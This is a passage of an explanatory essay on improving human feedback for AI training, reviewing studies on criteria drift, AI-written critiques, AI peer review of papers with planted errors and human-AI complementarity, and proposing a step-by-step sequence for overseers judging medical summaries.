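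Comparing pairs of responses can't reveal what both lack. Rezaei and colleagues told the AI to base new criteria only on the responses, not on its own knowledge. If both summaries omit the age limit, they don't differ on it, so the AI won't add a criterion for it.

### People discover criteria too

Reading outputs also changes what people say they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, nine people who build products with language models wrote tests for a system that picked out well-known names from tweets. As they graded its outputs, five wanted to add criteria for new kinds of mistake. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another, who hadn't graded anything before choosing criteria, thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

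The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. For instance, two first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the system. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its own participants, and reports that lay users who wrote criteria while reading outputs emphasized clarity, format and tone over technical correctness.

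An overseer who reads ten summaries that omit an age limit might come to see the omission as normal. Developers could guard against this by having overseers write their criteria before and after reading, and by keeping both versions. They could then treat any new criteria as likely discoveries and ask why any others were weakened.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI critic can point out a flaw instead of asking the overseer to think of it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize computer code. The model caught far more deliberately planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers think this was mainly because contractors working alone wrote shorter reviews. Contractors who started from the AI's comments wrote more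 comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the AI did by itself.

The contractors often kept or deleted the AI's comments, but less often added their own. Perhaps the AI had left little to add, or perhaps its comments determined where they looked. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often people with and without a critique find the flaws that the critique misses.

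A recent test suggests which flaws those would be. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that all of them missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. AI critics may therefore be weakest at finding omissions, which are the kind of flaw summary A has. However, Litvak's reviewers saw only the altered papers, while a critic of a summary could compare it with the original.

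AI and human reviewers also notice different things. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people wrote 80 percent of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall contribution, while AI reviewers concentrated more on surface problems, particular claims, experiments and formal mathematics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviewing at a large conference. People who commented on the trial said that the AI found technical mistakes human reviewers had overlooked, but that it also misread papers. If overseers mostly edit what an AI critic writes, their feedback could include more technical corrections but fewer of the broader judgements that people are better placed to make.

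False alarms seem easier to manage than missed problems. Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) preferred a critic that was too strict to one that was too lenient, because checking a doubtful complaint was easier than finding a problem nobody had raised. Several teaching assistants without AI help did not realize they had missed mistakes until they graded the final draft.

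How the AI presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the majority verdict of human raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 percent.

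Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI also showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. People improved with practice until the evidence no longer helped them, and by then the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. Seeing an AI's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the AI was right, but gave them no meaningful help when it was wrong. This gap did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. This is a reason for a critic reviewing a summary to put the summarized paper's sentence about patients under sixty next to the summary's claim and let the overseer decide whether the difference matters.

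### A sequence for the medical summary

These findings suggest starting with open questions when asking an overseer about summaries of the drug trial, because examples and lists can narrow what people think of.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| 1. Before seeing a summary, the overseer reads the paper and lists what a summary of it must get right. | Bond and colleagues recommend starting without help. They tested the harm from showing examples, but not this use. |
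| 2. The form warns that people usually miss about half of what matters, and asks the overseer to double the list. | Tested with students choosing internships, who wrote more. Bond and colleagues don't report how much more of the master list each request helped them cover. |
| 3. The overseer chooses between two summaries, then adds or rewords criteria. Developers keep the old wording. | Shankar and colleagues watched people revise criteria, but didn't test whether the revised ones were better. |
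| 4. An AI critic shows passages of the paper that a summary omits or contradicts, without a verdict. | Jain and colleagues tested evidence without verdicts for checking single sentences, but not for finding omissions. |
| 5. The overseer ticks relevant items on a list compiled from many overseers, then chooses again. | Tested with students, who recognized many objectives they had missed. The second choice is untested. |
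| 6. The overseer ranks the criteria and divides 100 points between pairs of them. | Netzer and Srinivasan tested this with cameras and laptops. |
| 7. Developers check the weights against choices between summaries that differ only in accuracy. | Untested as part of such a sequence. |

The sequence is too slow to repeat for every pair of summaries. Developers could run it in full with a few overseers for each kind of document and turn the result into a list for the other overseers. They would still need a different item for each paper, since "states who the drug helped" means something different for every trial.

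To test this fairly, researchers would give one group of overseers this sequence and another group a plain comment box, with the same amount of time for both. They would plant errors in some summaries and delete equally important facts from others, then train one system on each group's feedback. Experts who hadn't seen either group's criteria would check new summaries from both systems against the original papers. If the sequence only produced longer lists, the two systems would omit age limits about equally often.
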